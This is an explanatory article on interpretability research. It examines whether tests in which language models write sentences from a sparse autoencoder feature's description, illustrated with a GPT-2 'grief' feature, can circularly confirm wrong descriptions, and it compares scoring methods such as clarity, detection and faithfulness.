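# Circularity when language models write the tests for interpretability findings

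## What are features, steering vectors and their descriptions?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its output by examining the numbers inside it. In much of this work, a researcher, or more often a language model that the researcher has prompted, looks at one component of a network and writes a short phrase for what it seems to represent, such as "French place names", "closing brackets" or "grief". Somebody then has to check the phrase. Language models write fluent examples of almost anything for almost no money, so the check often uses sentences that a language model wrote from the phrase itself. Such a check can be circular, meaning that the finding and the test depend on each other in a way that lets a wrong description pass for the same reason it first looked right.

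### Activations and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use because it takes little compute to run, the list has 768 entries. An earlier sentence about a funeral can affect what the model writes next only through numbers like these.

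A single entry in a model's activations, or neuron, often doesn't correspond to a single concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) describes neurons that activate in several unrelated contexts. A likely cause is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, which it can do by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations. A direction is a fixed set of weights, one per entry. Multiplying each entry by its weight and adding up the products measures how strongly the activity points in that direction. A *feature* is a neuron or direction whose strength a researcher can read off for any text.

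To find useful directions without knowing in advance what they mean, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the first one's activations as a sum of a few features. Write x for the activations at one token. The SAE gives feature i the strength

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

and then rebuilds x by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. Training reduces the rebuilding error and, at the same time, a penalty on feature activity, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. When Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest had about 34 million features, and on an average token fewer than 300 of them were active. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, released SAEs for Google's open Gemma 3 models with 16,000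 to a million features, and aimed for between 10 and 150 active at once.

The SAE is trained without concept labels, and each feature it produces is a numbered direction. Someone later adds the hypothesis that the direction detects a particular concept. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, written for a general audience, defines a feature as essentially "a detector that lights up whenever the AI recognizes a specific concept", which fairly describes what researchers hope to get.

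### A feature called grief

Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, describes one from GPT-2 small as "words related to grief or mourning". A language model, called the *explainer*, usually writes these descriptions. It receives text snippets on which the feature is active, with the active tokens marked, and a request to say briefly what they have in common. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025), the explainer received 40 snippets per feature, each 32 tokens long.

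The description "words related to grief" fits the grief feature's snippets tolerably well, but a busy reader will remember it as "grief", which does not fit. Some snippets are about grief, such as those in which women in Gaza mourn two dead and Brazilian football fans mourn the Chapecoense players. The strongest activation, however, is 33.9, for a sentence about the colour of a mourning dove. The feature also activates on *Le Jeu de Mourre*, a painting of an apple whose title refers to a hand game (20.5), the exclamation "Good grief" (17.8) and a retailer "bereft of benefactors" (12.5). The activation is only 6.6 for a cycling manager who really is "devastated" by a "terrible ordeal".

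Different explainers can also describe the same feature differently. For a second GPT-2 small feature, Neuronpedia shows a description of a theme by GPT-3.5 Turbo, "phrases related to grief and mourning", and one by GPT-4o mini that mentions only the word "mourning" and its variations. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) note in their survey, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that descriptions vary with the prompt and the explainer, and that explainers tend to be too general. Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, raises the same doubt about published work on emotion in language models, asking whether the reported circuits detect emotional meaning or the word "devastated".

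### Steering vectors

Researchers read features, whereas a steering vector is a direction they add to the activations while the model is writing, to change what it writes. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) recorded a model's activations at one layer on the prompt "Love" and subtracted those for "Hate". They then multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added it at the same layer while the model continued another prompt. After "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, and the steered model with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

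A steering vector can also be built from many texts rather than a single pair of prompts. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 171 emotion words. For each word, they averaged Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations over stories about a character with that emotion, then subtracted the average across emotions. Their "sad" vector pushes the model towards words such as "grief" and "tears". Steering is appealing because it usually needs less data than retraining and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains.

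An SAE feature is also a direction, so it can be used to steer a model too. Templeton and colleagues fixed a Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum strength, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Researchers describe an SAE feature after finding its direction, whereas they build most steering vectors from words they have already chosen. The extreme case is the *persona vector*, a direction for a character trait, which researchers can extract from "nothing more than a natural-language description" of the trait, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The description of such a vector is at first an instruction for building it, and becomes a finding only if other evidence supports it.

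### Three claims in one word

The label "grief" on a feature can mean that the feature is active on all or nearly all texts about grief, that it is active only on such texts, or that it causes the model to write about grief. Templeton and colleagues call these properties sensitivity, specificity and influence on behaviour.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, formally define tests of whether a description is right about a neuron's inputs and its influence. Let ⟦E⟧ be the set of texts that fit a description E, and a(q) the neuron's activation on a text q. The description is right about inputs if, for every q in the test set, a(q) > 0 exactly when q belongs to ⟦E⟧. It can fail because the neuron doesn't activate on a text that fits, or because it activates on one that doesn't. To test influence, they replace the neuron's value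 with its value from a run on a different text. For example, suppose a neuron supposedly carries the year, and the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is". Replacing the neuron's value with one from a run on a different year should change the answer to the year after that one.

In practice, a feature can have some of these three properties without the others. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that activates only on apostrophes but not on all of them, because other features activate on the ones in words like "don't" and "we'll". In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) examined 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test of interpretability. They had a language model write new texts similar to each feature's activating examples, without giving it a description of the feature. Of these features, 82 activated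 on at most half of their new texts.

A feature's effect on the model's output can differ from what its activating inputs suggest. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but pushes the model towards the concept of war when amplified. Together, the inputs and the effect suggest that the feature represents trade wars and bidding wars. An explainer given only the inputs would have missed the link to war. Paulo and colleagues report a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs.

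Neuronpedia's page on the GPT-2 grief feature has some evidence on two of these points, specificity and influence, but none on sensitivity. It lists texts that activate the feature, which helps with specificity because anyone can read them and check whether they involve grief. It also lists the words the feature promotes, beginning with "mourn", "mourning" and "sorrow". This is only weak evidence of influence, because the list comes from a calculation about the next token and not from anything the model wrote. To assess sensitivity, a researcher would need texts about grief on which the feature stayed inactive, and a list of active texts cannot contain them.

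### Four roles, often fewer models

A language model often supplies those texts. A full test then involves four roles. The *subject model* is the one under study, and the explainer writes the description. The *test writer* uses the description to write sentences that should activate the feature, and usually some that should not. The *judge* rates or labels texts, and is often given the description as well.

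One model can fill more than one of the four roles. In an early version of the method, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*, used GPT-3 both to summarise the phrases that most strongly activated a component and to write the sentences that tested the summary. They needed no judge because the component's response to those sentences gave the score. The pipeline in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses existing documents, so it has no test writer, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is both explainer and judge. It describes each feature in at most 20 words, then predicts from the description how strongly each document activates the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the explainer and Gemini 1.5 Pro as the test writer, which wrote five sentences that should activate each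 feature and five neutral ones. GPT-4o mini also judged the steered text. In the emotion study by Sofroniew and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories and was also the subject model.

### Why researchers have test text written to order

The alternative is to search existing text, but many features rarely activate in it. The GPT-2 grief feature is active on only 0.027 per cent of tokens, about one in 3,700, even though grief is a common subject. Paulo and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B, with an SAE of 131,000 features per layer, over ten million tokens of web text. On average, 30 per cent of the features in a layer activated no more than 200 times, and 15 per cent never activated.

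Tests on random text can also miss a mistake in a description when the text that would expose it is rare. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" and an explainer that calls it "year 2000 and 2001". A test that includes five random texts from a corpus will catch the error only if at least one of them contains "2001". If a share p of all texts does, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p when p is small. With one such text in a thousand, about 995 tests out of 1,000 would miss the error. A model that wrote test sentences by sampling evenly from the description would put "2001" in half of them, and the error would be clear when the neuron failed to activate on those sentences. This is an argument for model-written tests, and a reason to hesitate before treating natural text as the safer default.

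There are also too many features for people to examine by hand. In the largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained, about 12 million features were active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. A person who spent five minutes on each would need about 500 working years. Paulo and colleagues put the price of model-written descriptions at $200 per million features. By comparison, Tian and colleagues' human check of their method covered 102 texts.

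Researchers can also tailor newly written text to the experiment. A corpus contains only the examples of grief that happen to be in it, many of them in news reports, judging by the Neuronpedia snippets. A test writer can write a story about a widower who sets two places for dinner, without using the word "grief", or a story about the same dinner with nobody missing. Sofroniew and colleagues asked for stories on 100 topics for every emotion, which keeps the mix of subjects even. In another experiment, they changed only the dose in a sentence about taking Tylenol for back pain, so the danger increased while the wording stayed almost the same.

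All of this depends on what the test writer does with its instructions. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported that sensitivity was hard to measure at scale, partly because it is difficult to generate text about a concept "in an unbiased fashion". A language model asked for sentences about grief may well write about funerals and widows and use the word "mourning", producing text much like the snippets that led an explainer to the description "grief". The GPT-2 feature would probably activate on most of these sentences whether it tracks an emotion or a handful of word stems. It is therefore unclear how much anyone can learn about the network from a test whose writer already has the description.

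## How does a language model write and score a test of a feature?

The basic model-written test of a feature is the generation test. A language model writes sentences from the feature's description, and the researcher checks whether the feature activates more when the subject model processes those sentences than when it processes other text. Research groups differ in what they ask the language model to write, what they compare its sentences with, and what they count as a success. These choices affect how easily a wrong description can pass.

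### From a description to a score

Gur-Arieh and colleagues use one of the simplest versions. They give the test writer the description, without the snippets that led to it, and ask for five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones that should not. They tell the writer to "include the words from the explanation" and to choose literal examples, "without trying to generalize". The neutral sentences should be "completely unrelated".

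For the GPT-2 grief feature, a test writer with these instructions might put "The widow was still mourning her husband" in the first list and "The printer needs a new cartridge" in the second. The researchers run all ten sentences through the subject model and record the feature's highest activation on any token in each. They use the highest activation because a feature may respond to only one word in a sentence. The description passes if the activating sentences have a higher average than the neutral ones.

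The subject model never receives the description, so its activations can contradict the description even when the explainer and the test writer agree on it. If the feature detected closing brackets, it would stay inactive on the text about the widow, and the description "grief" would fail the test.

The pass rule is lenient, though. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on one of the five activating sentences and 0 on the other nine. The averages are 2 and 0, so the description passes, although four of the five activating sentences did not activate the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no threshold may oversimplify, but it let them compare ways of writing descriptions across thousands of features. They also suspect that longer descriptions do better on this test because they give the writer more chances to include a token that activates the feature.

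### Freer prompts and stricter counts

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a framework that gives each description four separate scores, gives the test writer almost the opposite instruction. It asks for text that varies in style, length and context, and adds that the concept "does not need to be explicitly stated". If asked for text about grief, the writer could produce the story of the widower who sets two places for dinner. If the feature responds only to a handful of word stems, that story might expose the mistake in the description, whereas sentences full of the description's own words would probably hide it.

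*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses model-written sentences both to find a description of a feature and to score it. GPT-5 proposes several hypotheses about the feature, writes a sentence to test each one, and revises the hypotheses based on how strongly the feature activates. To score the final description, a language model writes new sentences from it. The description's *generative accuracy* is the share of these new sentences on which the feature's highest activation exceeds a threshold. The threshold is half the feature's highest activation in the ten existing snippets that activate it most.

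The strongest listed activation for the GPT-2 grief feature is 33.9, so the threshold would be about 17. A written sentence that activated the feature as strongly as the "Good grief" snippet (17.8) would count as a hit. A sentence with the same activation as the snippet about the devastated cycling manager (6.6) would not, although it is the only one of the two snippets about anything like grief. In the test with five sentences of each kind, an activation of 6.6 would be enough to help the description pass if the neutral sentences stayed near zero.

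A demanding threshold does help catch descriptions that are too broad. Neuronpedia describes one feature of Qwen3-4b as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". When Han and colleagues' system tried "won't" and "don't", the feature stayed inactive, and the system concluded that the feature responds to "can't". A test writer given the original description would probably use many different contractions, and most of its sentences would fail to activate the feature, so generative accuracy would be low. The description could still pass under the rule that compares averages if just one of five sentences contained "can't".

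### The clarity score

FADE's version of the generation score is called *clarity*. The researchers send the test writer 15 requests, remove duplicates from what comes back and compare the remaining texts with sentences from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They then consider every possible pair of one written text and one control text. The AUC (area under the curve) is the share of these pairs in which the feature activates more on the written text, with a tie usually counting as half. Clarity rescales that share:

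clarity = |2 × AUC − 1|

If the feature's activations don't distinguish the two groups, the AUC is 0.5 and clarity is 0. If every written text has a higher activation than every control, both scores are 1.

Suppose a feature's activations are 6, 5, 4, 3 and 0 on five written texts, and 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 on five controls. Pairing each written text with each control gives 25 pairs. The first four written texts have higher activations than all five controls, which gives 20 wins. The fifth loses to the controls at 2 and 1 and ties with the other three, which adds 1.5 because each tie counts as half a win. The AUC is 21.5/25, or 0.86, and clarity is 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72.

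The formula that Puri and colleagues print counts only outright wins, which gives an AUC of 20/25, or 0.80, and a clarity of 0.60. The treatment of ties matters for SAE features because they are inactive on most text, so ties at zero are common. A feature that is inactive on all ten texts has no wins, and the printed formula gives it a perfect score of |2 × 0 − 1| = 1. Counting ties as half gives 0, which is surely the right score. Comparing clarity scores from different software therefore requires knowing how each program treats ties.

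Clarity depends only on the order of the activations, not their size. If the 6 in the example were 600, the score would still be 0.72. The other two rules do use size. The averages are 3.6 and 0.6, so the description passes Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test. If the highest known activation of the feature were 9, the threshold for generative accuracy would be 4.5, and two of the five written texts would be hits, for a score of 0.4. In the earlier case, where one written sentence reached 10 and everything else stayed at 0, the description passed on averages, but its clarity would be 0.2.

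The bars around the formula turn a negative result into a positive one. The formula has them because a neuron can represent a concept by becoming less active. With the bars, clarity would still be 0.72 if the written texts and the controls in the example changed places. A feature that was active on ordinary sentences and inactive on grief could therefore get a high score for the description "grief".

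Other researchers have adopted the score. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025), whose team overlaps with FADE's, uses the framework for all its evaluations. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compares 50 written texts with 50 random ones for each feature. In that paper, replacing GPT-4o mini with the larger GPT-4o as both explainer and test writer raised average clarity from 0.45 to 0.59 for one method of describing GPT-2 features, but only from 0.71 to 0.73 for another. The GPT-2 features were the same throughout, so a clarity score partly reflects the models that wrote the description and the test.

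### What the control text makes easy

The test writer is instructed to make the neutral sentences unrelated, so they differ from the activating ones in almost every way. A feature that responds to hospitals, family members or any sad story could pass as a grief feature, because a neutral sentence about a printer cartridge contains none of these. The test can show that the description names roughly the right topic, but it cannot distinguish grief from related topics.

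Puri and colleagues take their controls at random from existing text because they worry that a model told to avoid a concept would write unnatural sentences. This avoids that problem, but the two groups then also differ in source, since a language model writes the sentences about the concept and the controls come from a corpus. By size, about a third of FADE's selection from the Pile is web pages, and a quarter is biomedical papers and abstracts. If the concept is grief, a model's sentence about a widow differs from a sentence in a kidney study in vocabulary, tone and purpose, as well as in being about grief. A feature that responded to storytelling could therefore score well under the description "grief".

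Random controls also seldom contain the text that would expose a mistake, such as the "2001" in Huang and colleagues' example. Paulo and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, random controls cannot show whether a feature responds to a word only in a certain context or wherever the word appears. If a feature responds to "grief" in any sense, including "good grief", random controls would probably not reveal it.

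Generative accuracy uses no controls, so a feature can pass by being strongly active on nearly everything. Suppose a feature responds to commas and an explainer wrongly labels it "grief". Almost every written sentence with a comma will count as a hit. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test, both lists contain commas, so the wrong description passes about half the time, depending on which list has the higher average activation. Clarity works best here, giving the wrong description a score near 0 as long as the written texts contain commas about as often as the corpus does.

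The comma example also shows that a pass rate has no fixed chance level. A wrong description of a feature that is always somewhat active passes the comparison of averages about half the time, but a wrong description of a sparse feature usually produces ten zeros and fails. In one of Gur-Arieh and colleagues' methods, the explainer is given only the words that a feature promotes in the model's output. The resulting descriptions passed for 71 per cent of the neurons they tested in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but for only 6 per cent of one group of SAE features in GPT-2. The neuron descriptions may well have been better, but part of the gap could be because neurons are active on most text.

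None of these automated scores uses controls that come close to the description. In a study by Boggust and colleagues, 24 AI practitioners wrote such controls. For each description, the researchers asked them for three phrases that matched it and one that almost did. The researchers' own example was a feature for the length of prison sentences, with "spent four years behind bars" as a match and "spent four years living in California" as the near miss. A feature that responded to any length of time would activate on both phrases, which would show that the description was too narrow. The practitioners, like the language models, wrote from the description, so the benefit comes from asking for a near miss, and asking a language model for one would provide it too.

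### Scores from existing text

A researcher can also start with natural text on which the feature's activations are already known, give the description to a judge, and score how well the judge's answers match the activations.

The oldest of these scores is *simulation*, which Steven Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023. The judge receives the description and a text, and predicts how active the feature will be on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This test is demanding because the judge has to identify which words activate the feature as well as which texts do. It is also expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost about $219,000 if the judge predicted one token at a time. To limit the cost, researchers have usually used few texts, most of which activate the feature, so they learn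 little about whether the description wrongly covers texts that don't activate it.

Paulo and colleagues therefore propose *detection*, which would cost about $5,500 for the same number of features. The judge reads the description and five snippets, some of which activate the feature, and answers 1 or 0 for each. In their main comparisons they use 100 activating and 100 non-activating snippets per feature, so guessing gives a detection score of about 0.5. They take the activating snippets from the whole range of activation strengths, which matters because descriptions based only on the strongest examples often fail on weaker ones.

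*Fuzzing* is detection with some tokens marked, and the judge has to say whether the marked tokens fit the description. Snippets that don't activate the feature have no active tokens to mark, so Boggust and colleagues copy the pattern of marks from the activating snippets. Otherwise the judge could use the number of marks to tell the two kinds of snippet apart.

Detection and fuzzing can give very different scores for the same description. One feature in Gemma 2 9B was active on the word "is" in certain sentences, and its description amounted to linking verbs, mostly in formal or descriptive writing. In fuzzing, "is" was marked, so the judge could match it to the description, and the score was 0.9. In detection, nothing was marked, and the judge had to decide which sentences would activate the feature. The description was right about the kind of word but gave almost no help with the context,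 and linking verbs are very common, so the detection score was 0.43, slightly worse than guessing.

In FADE, the judge instead rates 500 existing texts per feature by how clearly they express the description, using 0 for not at all, 1 for partly and 2 for clearly. The researchers discard the texts rated 1 and sort the rest from strongest to weakest activation of the feature. *Purity* measures whether the texts at the top of that list are the ones that fit the description. For each text that fits, the researchers calculate what share of the texts from the top of the list through that one fit, and purity is the average of those shares. A related score, *responsiveness*, applies the clarity formula to the same ratings, using texts that fit in place of written texts and texts that don't fit as the controls.

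Five snippets for the GPT-2 grief feature show how much purity depends on how the judge reads a description, even when the activations stay the same. In order of activation, the snippets are the mourning dove, the painting *Le Jeu de Mourre*, "Good grief", the retailer "bereft of benefactors" and the devastated cycling manager. If the judge takes the description to mean the emotion, only the last of the five fits, so purity is 1/5, or 0.2. If the judge takes it to mean words connected with grief and accepts everything except the painting, the shares of texts that fit, counted at each fitting text, are 1, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5. Purity is their average, about 0.8.

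Boggust and colleagues explain that different mistakes also lower generation scores and scores from existing text. If a description is too broad, the test writer produces many examples that don't activate the feature, and the generation score falls. Puri and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to having something "under one's belt" but has the description "belt". A writer that sees only "belt" is unlikely to use the idiom. If the description is too narrow, the generation score can stay high. Given the description "mourning doves", a writer would mention mourning doves in every sentence, and the grief feature would probably activate each time. Detection would expose this mistake, because the judge would reject all the activating snippets about funerals and football fans.

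A description can therefore improve much more on one kind of score than on the other. For ten features in a late layer of the model GPT-OSS-20b, Han and colleagues report a generative accuracy of 0.12 for Neuronpedia's descriptions and 0.67 for their own. On a simulation score, which they call predictive accuracy, the results were 0.52 and 0.68. Their system had refined its descriptions by writing sentences and checking the activations, which in effect optimized them for generative accuracy. The smaller improvement in predictive accuracy, which is measured on existing text, is better evidence that their descriptions were more accurate.

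### The output test

All the scores so far concern the texts that activate a feature. To test how a feature influences what the model writes, Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplify it by holding its activation at a chosen value while the subject model continues short openings such as "I think". Using three openings and four settings, they get 12 short texts. They produce two more sets in the same way, each by amplifying a different randomly chosen feature. A judge then receives the original feature's description and all three sets, and picks the set that matches the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

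For a feature with the description "urgent global issues such as epidemics and invasions", the amplified model wrote about an opioid epidemic, a migration crisis and "an invasion of worms in my barn". Worms in a barn aren't a global issue, but the word "invasion" makes the judge's choice easy. The researchers tell the judge to look for either the description's literal words or its themes, so a correct choice doesn't show whether the feature promotes the words or the themes.

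The amplification has to stay within limits. At higher settings, a feature for purchasing made the model repeat "purchase" over and over, which any judge could match to the description. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore chose settings that change the model's next-token predictions by a fixed amount. They also gave 100 of the judge's matching tasks to three graduate students, and a statistical comparison supported using the language model in place of human judges.

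FADE measures a feature's influence with a score called *faithfulness*, which uses no rival sets. The subject model continues 50 existing texts with the feature set to several strengths, and a judge rates whether each continuation expresses the description. Let R₀ be the share of continuations that do so with the feature set to zero, and R the share at the most effective strength. Faithfulness is (R − R₀)/(1 − R₀), or 0 if R is no higher than R₀. A rise from 10 to 40 per cent would give 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33. Puri and colleagues calculate faithfulness only for features that score at least 0.5 on both clarity and responsiveness, so a feature that strongly affects the output gets no faithfulness score if its inputs are poorly described.

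### Who sees the description

In each of these tests, at least one language model is given the description. In the table, a text's label is the answer counted as correct, for example that the text should activate the feature or that it fits the description.

| Score | Who wrote the text | Who or what labelled it | Who saw the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five activating and five neutral sentences | Test writer | Test writer, by placing each sentence in one of the two lists | Test writer |
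| Clarity | Test writer for the examples; mostly people for the controls | Nobody; the label depends on where the text came from | Test writer |
| Generative accuracy | Test writer; no controls | Nobody; every sentence should activate the feature | Test writer |
| Simulation | Mostly people | The feature's activation on each token | Judge |
| Detection | Mostly people | The feature's activation somewhere in the text, or its absence | Judge |
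| Fuzzing | Mostly people; the researchers' software adds the marks | The feature's activation on the marked tokens, or its absence | Judge |
| Purity and responsiveness | Mostly people | Judge | Judge |
| Output test | Subject model, with a feature amplified | The researchers' record of which feature they amplified | Judge |
| Faithfulness | Subject model, with the feature at several strengths | Judge | Judge |

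## What does passing a model-written test show?

A description can fail a model-written test even when the explainer and the test writer associate it with the same scenes, because the score depends on the subject model's activations. Suppose the explainer chose the word "grief" after reading passages about widows and funerals, and the test writer, given that word, writes new passages about widows and funerals. The subject model's activations can still be zero on the new passages, so passing the test shows more than agreement between the other two models.

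### Descriptions that fail

Puri and colleagues discuss a feature that responds to the idiom "under someone's belt". The description "belt" is nearly right, since every use of the idiom contains the word, but text written from that description didn't activate the feature strongly, and its clarity was low. On existing text, the same description scored high on both responsiveness and purity, because the snippets that activate the feature do mention a belt, and a judge asked whether they express "belt" can reasonably say yes. Here the model-written test revealed a mistake that didn't show up in the scores from existing text, which is the opposite of what the charge of circularity predicts.

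Other descriptions fail more completely. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe features and compared its descriptions with those on Neuronpedia. One feature in Gemma 2 9B had the published description "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence written from that description, about wrapping a button inside a div in an HTML template, gave an activation of exactly 0. Their model described the feature as references to the Dart programming language and its core library, and a sentence written from that description gave an activation of 135.54. For a feature in Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5 had proposed third-person singular verbs ending in "-s". The test sentence began "The analyst checks the figures twice before she signs the report", which contains two such verbs, but the activation was again 0. He and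 colleagues' model described this feature as responding to film titles containing the word "Hates".

He and colleagues chose these two cases to show their method at its best, so their averages are a better guide to how often published descriptions fail. They tested Neuronpedia's default descriptions on two layers in each of three models, with 300 features per layer. Depending on the layer, only 16 to 38 per cent of the sentences written from those descriptions reached half of the feature's highest recorded activation. Under Gur-Arieh and colleagues' more lenient comparison of averages, 38 to 70 per cent of the descriptions passed, so a substantial share failed even the easier test.

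### How much a pass is worth

How much passing a test shows depends on how often wrong descriptions would also pass, and on which wrong descriptions there is reason to worry about. Knowing that the test can fail isn't enough to determine this.

The usual rule for weighing evidence in this way, the law of likelihood, appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*. A result supports one hypothesis over another if the first makes the result more probable, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly. The size of either probability alone is irrelevant. So it means nothing by itself that a correct description would pass 95 per cent of the time. (The classical school of statistics rejects the law as a general account of evidence, but the comparison below needs very little of it.)

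Suppose a feature is labelled "grief", but it might track either the emotion or only funeral words, such as "mourning", "widow" and "coffin". In this invented example, a feature that tracks the emotion passes an ordinary generation test 95 per cent of the time. One that tracks only funeral words passes 90 per cent of the time, because most sentences about grief contain one of them. A pass then favours the emotion hypothesis by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06 to 1. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before the test should be about 51 per cent confident after a pass that the feature tracks the emotion.

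If the test writer must avoid funeral words, both kinds of feature become less likely to pass. A true grief feature might now pass 90 per cent of the time, since some sentences will be too subtle to activate it, and a funeral-word feature might pass 10 per cent of the time. A pass now favours grief by 9 to 1, so the same person should be 90 per cent confident that the feature represents grief.

| Test | Rival to "grief" | Pass rate if "grief" is right | Pass rate if the rival is right | A pass favours "grief" by | A failure favours the rival by |
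|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sentences about grief | Closing brackets | 95% | 1% | 95 to 1 | 19.8 to 1 |
| Any sentences about grief | Funeral words | 95% | 90% | 1.06 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| Sentences about grief without funeral words | Funeral words | 90% | 10% | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

The first two rows describe the same test, and I think most of the disagreement about circularity comes from looking at only one of them. A pass is excellent evidence that the feature doesn't detect closing brackets, but almost no evidence that it doesn't detect funeral words. Ruling out closing brackets is useful to someone sorting through a million features with no idea what any of them does, but someone who wants to claim that a model represents an emotion needs to rule out funeral words too.

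Repeating the easy test won't fix this, because the passes are not independent. A funeral-word feature that was active on the first batch of sentences about widows will be active on the second for the same reason, so ten thousand more sentences from the same prompt would mostly make the first result more precise. If the passes were independent, each would multiply the ratio by about 1.06, and 41 of them would together provide as much evidence as one pass on the harder test.

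### How a wrong description gets through

A pass rate of 90 per cent for a wrong description may sound pessimistic, but there are several ordinary ways to arrive at one.

The test writer may supply only stock examples. A language model given the word "grief" is likely to start with a death, though people also grieve for marriages, careers and countries. If the feature responds only to bereavement, the description is too broad, but a test that includes no other kind of grief won't reveal this. Tests can miss differences between languages in the same way. Puri and colleagues warn that a model may leave out the language when it describes a feature for a concept in English, but name it when the feature responds to the concept in another language. A test writer given an English description will presumably write its examples in English, so a feature that stays inactive on French text about grief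 would pass as a feature for grief in general.

The instructions can make this worse. In the prompt that He and colleagues used to score descriptions during training, the writer must check whether an independent reader would summarise each text with the same concept. This keeps out unrelated text, but it also favours a text about a funeral over one about a widower who sets two places for dinner, because a reader is more likely to name grief after reading about the funeral. Their prompt for the final evaluation calls for varied contexts and scenarios, but still requires every sentence to "unambiguously match the feature description".

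A different problem arises when the examples contain the words that actually activate the feature. Neuronpedia described a feature of GPT-OSS-20b as mentions of terrestrial, land-based contexts such as habitats, ecosystems and animals. Han and colleagues found that it responds to the token "terrestrial" and to fragments such as "restrial". A model writing examples from the published description would very likely use the word. It would have to if it were told to include the description's own words, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues and He and colleagues each do in one of their tests. The feature would activate, and the published description would pass. Varying the subject wouldn't help either. Sentences about terrestrial snails, terrestrial television and terrestrial planets would all activate the feature, and they could easily convince a reader that the model has a rich concept of life on land.

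The description can also decide what counts as a right answer. Testing on existing text did not expose the problem with "belt" because the judge was asked whether each snippet expressed "belt", which doesn't distinguish the idiom from the garment. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a clearer example. The researchers trained Gemma 3 models on Neuronpedia descriptions, up to 48,000 per SAE, to describe an SAE feature from its direction alone, with no example texts. They then gave a judge the new description of an unseen feature and Neuronpedia's description of the same feature, and counted how often the two agreed. With the largest model and the most training data, the descriptions agreed for 56 per cent of 1,000 features sampled from across the SAE, after a strict filter for well-supported descriptions.

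This result is impressive because the model had only a list of numbers to work from. It shows that the direction carries information about Neuronpedia's description of the feature. But the judge never sees an activation. If Neuronpedia's description is "belt", then "belt" counts as correct, and a model that correctly answered "having something under one's belt" could lose the point. Meng and colleagues write that agreement with the reference descriptions does not establish that a new description is correct, because a language model inferred those references from activating examples.

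### What else activates the feature

All of these mistakes concern texts that fit the description. A generation test is worse at detecting texts that activate the feature but don't fit the description.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, explain the logic with an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind, and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other triples. Many guessed something like "increasing by 2" and tried 6, 8, 10, which Wason told them also fitted. The rule was "increasing numbers", so every triple that increased by 2 would have fitted. Only a triple that broke their own rule, such as 2, 4, 7, could have shown them that it was too narrow.

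Klayman and Ha use "positive test" to mean trying a case that should have the property in question if the hypothesis is right. Sentences written from a description are positive tests of that description. If a feature responds to all sad news but is described as "grief", every sentence about grief activates it, and the description gets a perfect score even though it is too narrow. A sentence about a factory closing would expose the mistake, but a writer asked for sentences about grief has no reason to produce one.

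Positive tests can, however, show that a hypothesis is too broad. If Wason's rule had been "consecutive even numbers", then testing 1, 3, 5 would have shown that "increasing by 2" was too broad. Han and colleagues' system detected the overly broad description of the contraction feature in the same way. Generation scores therefore fall when a description is too broad but can stay high when it is too narrow, as Boggust and colleagues point out.

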